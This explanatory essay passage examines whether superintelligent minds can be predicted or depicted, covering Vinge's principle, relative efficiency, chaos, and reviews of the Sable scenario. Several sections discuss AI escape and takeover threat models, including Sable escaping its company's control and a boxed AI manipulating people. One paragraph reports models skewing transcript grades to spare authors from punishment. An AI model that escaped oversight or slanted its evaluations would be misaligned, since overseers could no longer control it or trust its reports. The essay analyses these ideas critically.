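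His answer was that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. A person can write "8,051 = 83 × 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a reader who sees only 8,051 and must predict the rest has to factor it. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them instantly, but no published method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a useful time. Similarly, a scientist writes down a result after running the experiment, while a predictor has to anticipate it. Even nonsense can be hard to predict. Anyone can make up a silly word, but a mind would have to know you extraordinarily well to give your next one a 20 percent chance.

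This argument concerns what very good prediction would require, and a real model may predict far less well. One commenter imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's choice beforehand. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, but a player who ignores the message and wins a third of the time has shown no skill, however hard perfect play would be. Yudkowsky's examples do show that being as smart as someone is not enough to predict them.

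### Approving a successor

Anyone who builds a mind better than their own must decide whether to switch it on without knowing exactly what it will do. A program that rewrites its own code faces the same decision. If it checked each of its successor's choices in advance, it would have to do the successor's thinking itself, which would leave little reason to create the successor.

Arbital concludes that the designer must approve its successor without knowing the successor's exact sensory information, internal state or outputs. In tiling agents theory, which studies agents that build other agents or modify themselves, these may appear only inside quantifiers, that is, in statements about all or some possible actions. For example, the designer may rely on the claim that before every action, the successor will have found that the action serves the goal, but not on the claim that the successor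 will take action 17.

Deep Blue's programmers reasoned this way informally. They knew how their program searched possible continuations and compared the results, so they could be confident that it would steer towards winning positions. Arbital calls such reasoning Vingean reflection. The term even covers an agent considering whether to think for another minute, since the agent can't yet know what it will conclude.

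### What stays predictable

Some critics reject the claim that people can know nothing about a world run by smarter minds, which is much broader than Vinge's principle. *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998) collects several replies to Vinge, including one from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was "not at all sure" that such unpredictability would hold. If it did, he argued, nobody would have a reason to try to make the transition go well, because nobody could anticipate the effects of trying. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and competing agents to behave in some ways as economics predicts. These predictions are about outcomes, so they are compatible with the copying argument.

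In the same collection, the economist Robin Hanson objects to Vinge's comparison of humans with goldfish. He argues that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans have general language and a developed science of mind, and can understand much about minds more capable than their own. This is a good reply to the claim that smarter minds are incomprehensible, but a person can understand how a chess program works and still be unable to predict its next move.

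Bostrom also suggested that the values of whoever creates the first superintelligence might determine much of the future, because the superintelligence could make the world fit the values they gave it. He granted that this assumes they make no serious mistake in building it, and that people might still be unable to work out which arrangement of matter best serves a given value.

In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that finding out a system's goals requires predicting its behaviour. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to solve mazes or to prefer red floors, in which case it will start painting the ground once it has paint. Deep Blue avoids this difficulty because its programmers wrote the criterion for winning into the code. The problem is serious for systems that acquire their goals in training.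 The passenger on the way to the airport would face it too if the friend had secretly planned a surprise party across town. Each turn would look as reasonable as before, but the passenger would be wrong to predict that they would arrive at the airport.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that no simple method could establish for certain whether a highly intelligent system will stay within safe limits. If such a method existed, the system could apply it to itself and learn the result of its own deliberation before deliberating, which they consider impossible. That is plausible for exact decisions but much less so for limits on them. A vegetarian who hasn't decided what to cook tonight can already be confident that it won't contain meat.

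Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the copying argument as a formal proof about superintelligence, which he defines as smarter than any person. The proof doesn't support his conclusion that completely safe AI will forever be impossible. It rules out predicting every specific action, but Yampolskiy allows for statistical predictions better than chance. To call a system safe, people need to know that it won't do certain things, and they may be able to know that without predicting what it will do instead.

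Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, by which no single method can decide for every program whether it will behave in a given way. In response to a similar argument, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that engineers build reliable calculators even though no method can decide for every possible program whether it will always calculate correctly. Engineers can do this because they only have to check the calculators they build.

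The laws of nature allow some predictions even about a mind with unknown goals. Yampolskiy quotes an example from Arbital: even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents, because chemists have measured the rules of chemistry so precisely. Arbital expresses less confidence about human psychology, where much remains unknown and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it.

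## What this means for imagining a superintelligence

Vinge advised authors to keep superhuman minds offstage. That is hard for people arguing about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, because they have to say something about how it would act. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a test for such descriptions in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book arguing that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. They write that if the whole audience can see a blatant flaw in a villain's plan, a really intelligent villain would see it too.

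### Ultron's plan

Their example is the superhero film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. The inventor Tony Stark builds an AI called Ultron to promote world peace, and Ultron decides that the surest way to end war is to end humanity. It uses rockets to lift a city into the sky, planning to drop it like a meteor. Flying humanoid robots guard the city, and the heroes defeat them by punching.

In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model much weaker than today's, to describe this plan and then to say whether Ultron had more effective ways to reach its goals. GPT-4o promptly gave a long list. They anticipate the objection that GPT-4o got its ideas from the internet, and answer that Ultron could have read the internet too.

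The exchange doesn't show that anything on the list would have worked. GPT-4o's answer only required noticing that the film's plan was slow and easy to interrupt, which takes far less ability than designing an army of flying robots. Ultron can design the robots but misses these flaws in its plan, so the audience has little reason to believe in its intelligence.

An author can apply the test without being a genius by asking friends or a chatbot for better plans than the villain's. The author then either has the villain adopt each plan or gives a reason in the story why it would fail. Ultron's writers could have kept the flying city if they had given him a good reason to reject the alternatives, much as Yudkowsky changed Hermione's circumstances instead of her judgment.

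### Relative efficiency

The test is based on a more general idea, relative efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient relative to you, within some domain, if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict. The agent may still make errors. The idea applies to both predictions (epistemic efficiency) and actions (instrumental efficiency).

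For predictions, imagine that aliens with thousands of years more science than ours estimate the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. They will get it wrong, because even a superintelligence couldn't work out the exact number. But suppose you reason that hydrogen atoms are very light, so the aliens will probably overlook that and guess ten percent too low. They can think of that as well, and will already have corrected for it. If A is their estimate and X the true number, then on everything you know, the average error you should expect is

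E(X − A) = 0

even though X − A itself is almost certainly not zero.

Stock prices are the most familiar example. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an uncle who loves *Super Mario Bros.* and therefore buys Nintendo shares at $14.81. The people selling to him have heard of Super Mario too. If nobody in finance had, the first fund to find out would have bought shares until the price rose, leaving no profit for the uncle. Next month's price may be very different, but he can't tell from the game's popularity which way it will move. But the market isn't efficient relative to everyone. Some friends of Yudkowsky and Soares made good money by foreseeing how the COVID lockdowns would affect prices before other traders did.

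An agent's actions are efficient relative to you if its strategy gets it at least as much of what it wants as the best strategy you can think of. Most people should regard Magnus Carlsen this way at chess. He would probably beat you even if he started without one of his rooks. If one of his moves looks like a blunder, you have probably missed something. You can't trust a player who is only somewhat better than you that much, because some of the blunders you think you see will be real. Carlsen makes losing moves against Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human, but you couldn't have told him which moves to play instead.

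Arbital applies this to an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips. Someone predicts that it will follow plan X, and you think of a plan Y that would make more paperclips. You can conclude that the AI won't choose X, unless X is better or Y is worse than you think. It may not choose Y either, since it may have found something better than both. You can therefore expect the AI to do at least as well as your best plan, even if you can't predict what it will do and it doesn't know everything.

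Under Vinge's Law, a character's plan can't be better than the best one the author can find or borrow, and relative efficiency means it shouldn't be worse. A fictional superintelligence that plans in front of the reader therefore has to use that plan, while a real one would do at least as well and might do much better.

A commenter on Arbital's entry objects that few arguments about dangerous AI need such a strong assumption, because a system could be dangerous while smarter than people in only some ways. Someone replying agrees that the assumption is often stronger than the conclusion requires. In fiction, too, an AI with blind spots is realistic, since GPT-4o could improve on Ultron's plan and still make mistakes that any user could spot. The audience can fairly complain only if the story presents the AI as smarter than everybody at everything and then has it overlook the obvious.

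### Chaos and the limits of foresight

A predictor would make some errors no matter how intelligent it was. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue this in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* using chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the usual example. More than about ten days ahead, historical averages predict it better than a detailed simulation does.

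Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, analyzes an idealized pinball machine. A ball bounces without friction among three discs of radius R = 2 cm, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. Suppose the ball arrives a small distance d to one side of where you expected. The surface it hits is then tilted by an angle of at least d/R relative to the surface at the expected point. The bounce doubles that angle, so the ball reaches the next disc at least 2dL/R, or 5d, off course.

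Nobody can determine the ball's starting position much more precisely than the width of an atom, about 10<sup>−10</sup> meters, without making its speed less certain. After 12 bounces, an error of that size has grown by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, about 244 million, to 2.4 cm, and nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disc. Better instruments don't help much. A camera accurate to a hundredth of a millimeter lets us predict about five bounces, and making it a hundred thousand times more accurate adds only seven.

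This rules out one popular kind of mastermind. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which an AI locked in a box says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, starting a chain of events that ends with the AI controlling the world. No mind could plan that, because an unpredictable system would intervene somewhere along the chain. The page also suggests that human brains may be partly chaotic, which would make people harder to manipulate than they are in such stories.

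But chaos limits planning much less than it limits prediction. Heninger points out that professional pinball players catch the ball on the flippers and send it up ramps that return it, so they rarely need to know where a ball will go among the discs. In a discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, one reader quotes Gwern Branwen as saying that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, limited mainly by fatigue. Another comment cites fusion reactors, which hold chaotic plasma in place by correcting it very quickly. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos made planning impossible, humans couldn't plan either.

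It is harder to say how much the advantage shrinks. AI Impacts discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who cite Swedish data in which doctors, judges and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less for long-term goals, and that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts thinks the conclusion is unlikely, because chief executives may also need charisma, and because intelligence still gives some advantage in a chaotic world. So a believable superintelligence would be more like the pinball professional than a prophet. It would prefer plans that don't depend on unpredictable events, and would correct its plans as it goes.

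### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares attempted their own depiction in the middle part of their book, a story about Sable, an AI created by a fictional company called Galvanic. They made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, but Sable escapes the company's control and humanity dies out.

*Resources for Part II*, a page of the online supplement, says that the scenario "isn't a prediction". Each choice in it may be plausible, but the chance that all of them come true falls quickly as the choices add up, as it does for the schemes in *Death Note* that depend on several guesses. According to the page, the outcome is much easier to predict because many paths lead to it, so the story gives Sable several options where possible and follows one.

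They also adjusted the story to suit readers. *Why did you pick this setup?* explains that they set it in the near future because that is easier to write, though they expect the real future to be much stranger. They compare the task to describing social media and obesity to people in 1925, most of whom had never listened to a radio or seen a refrigerator, and so they call their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* adds that they deliberately made events slow and comprehensible. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have skipped most of two chapters, but they thought readers would find that harder to believe.

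One story can't show that nearly all paths end the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that ten or a hundred would be more convincing, and they sketch three other openings. In the first, a breakthrough gives AI long-term memory or lets it learn more efficiently. In the second, progress stalls for years before somebody finds a better algorithm. In the third, AI gradually takes over more of the economy without any breakthrough, until one day it could push humans aside. They say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book, and they invite doubters to write their own detailed stories. In their experience, optimistic stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. But doubters dispute how easy alignment would realistically be, so writing more stories won't settle the disagreement.

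### What reviewers made of it

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for *Asterisk*, Collier finds only some elements of the scenario plausible. She objects that a fast takeoff, a sudden jump from below human ability to far above it, plays a major role in the story although the book barely defends it. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, by the novelist who wrote *Crystal Society* (2016), replies that Sable can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost control, and that Yudkowsky and Soares wrote it that way to show they don't need a fast takeoff. He seems to be right about the story. Collier also argues that if progress is gradual, people will have more than one chance to get things right. He answers that practice on weaker systems may help, but nobody can practice on one that is able to take over the world. A story can't resolve that disagreement, because it is about engineering.

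The video channel AI in Context later made a 40-minute retelling of the book's Sable scenario with some details changed. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes. For example, the book's Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words, and the channel made it more like existing models. The story kept its ending, which fits the book's claim that such details matter little. But this is weak evidence for the claim, because a storyteller can attach the same ending to almost any details.

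Even some sympathetic readers want *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to make a weaker claim. *Book Review*, a favorable review on LessWrong, would add "probably" before "dies". *I enjoyed most of IABIED* objects that the book sometimes says a superintelligence made with techniques like today's would kill everyone, and sometimes drops the condition about techniques. The condition matters because better techniques might lead to a different outcome.

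### Moves that nobody can name

The book's best guess is that a superintelligence would use technology its victims hadn't known was possible, as if they were "the Aztecs facing down guns". Transformer's otherwise critical *Book Review* admires this explanation of why nobody can predict a superintelligence's method. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues more hopefully that a superintelligence would have to obey the same physical laws as humans, so its inventions might look familiar. But the Aztecs didn't foresee guns, even though guns obeyed the same laws as their own weapons.

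An appeal to unknown moves can make an argument impossible to refute, because if a critic shows that one plan is unworkable, a defender can reply that the AI would find another. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make a related complaint about the AI's motives. The three founded the company Mechanize, and critics had told them their work would destroy the world. They say the book's theory makes no testable predictions about existing systems, because it can explain friendly behavior as a disguise. By that reasoning, they write, a coworker who brings homemade cookies might be planning to poison the office. A commenter answers that logical arguments count too, not just experiments, and that some dangerous behavior may not appear until systems are very capable.

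A logical argument can be good evidence, but it is only as good as its premises. You can test the claim that Stockfish will beat you at chess by playing a game, even if the claim doesn't specify the moves. Nobody can run that test with the whole world at stake. In that case, an appeal to unknown moves shows that "I can't see how it would win" doesn't imply "it can't win", but by itself it gives no reason to think that the AI would win, or would want to.

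### Chess has records

A club player can be almost certain of losing to a grandmaster because ratings summarize thousands of earlier games. No such record exists for action in the world at large. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody on Earth has a worldwide reputation for never doing stupid things in general. Companies don't have that reputation either. Arbital notes that a company's share price often jumps when the company fires its chief executive, because many traders had known for years that keeping that person was a mistake but had no way to profit by correcting it.

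Readers of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, argued about whether we can infer anything about politics from superiority at chess. One asked why the most intelligent people aren't already in charge. Another doubted that an AI could become extremely good at persuasion, since it could learn only as fast as it could try things out on real people. The usual answer is that persuasion is a form of intelligence too, so a mind that was much better at everything would also be better at politics. That follows from the definition, but it doesn't show that anyone can build such a mind.

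One reader instead cited the historical examples of Hernán Cortés in Mexico and Robert Clive in India, who overcame much larger states partly through cunning. Another suspected survivorship bias, because people remember the adventurers who won and forget the equally able ones who didn't. These cases make it plausible that a small group with better plans can defeat a large society, but without a count of the failures, they can't justify expecting it to win nearly as reliably as a grandmaster beats a weaker player.

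Chess also has a known goal. Soares told Semafor that most possible outcomes are bad for people because "happy, healthy, flourishing people" are rarely the most efficient solution to a problem. This assumes that the AI pursues some goal of its own, and Changing Lanes' *Book Review* argues that the book never establishes that a capable AI must want anything. When the newsletter reposted the review, it added some evidence against its own position. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts. When told that a bad grade would get the transcript's author punished, the models gave good grades about 74 percent of the time. When told that good grades would lead to punishment, they gave them 3 percent of the time. Something besides the quality of the work clearly affected the grades. But if that was a desire, it looks like a wish to spare somebody, not the alien purpose that the book's ending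 depends on.

### Yudkowsky's warning about fiction

In 2007, long before Sable, Yudkowsky warned against using stories as evidence. More than half the time he tried to introduce advanced AI, people first asked whether he meant something like *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argues that a story is never a rational forecast, because it has no probabilities. A character can be ignorant, but the author has to decide which weapon the hero is carrying and can't write that it is a sword with 30 percent probability and a crowbar with 20 percent. Viewers don't believe the film happened, but they still treat it like a historical case and ask whether the same thing will happen again.

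Yudkowsky had made the mistake himself. In a discussion of whether linking brains to computers would make people much smarter, someone mentioned Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, whose most advanced traveler, Tunç Blumenthal, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realized he was treating a fictional character as evidence. Tunç's weakness shows only what Vinge chose to write. Vinge believed that no author could portray such a mind at full strength, which gave him a reason unrelated to forecasting to make Tunç weak.

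That reason applies to most fiction about superintelligence, and authors also usually want the heroes to have a chance. Yudkowsky quotes Nick Bostrom's observation that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning, because they wouldn't be much fun to watch, even though such an extinction may be much more likely than a victory over invading robots. Someone who learned about superintelligence from films would therefore probably underestimate how hard it would be to beat.

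The Sable story lacks that bias, but it was meant to persuade, and its authors say that some people find the danger "a lot more real" when they vividly imagine one path to ruin. The 2007 essay warns about this effect. Writing a scenario can expose a gap in an argument, and a reader who finds no gap may reasonably become a little more confident in the argument. If the story makes extinction feel much more likely than the book's arguments did, most of the difference comes from its vividness.
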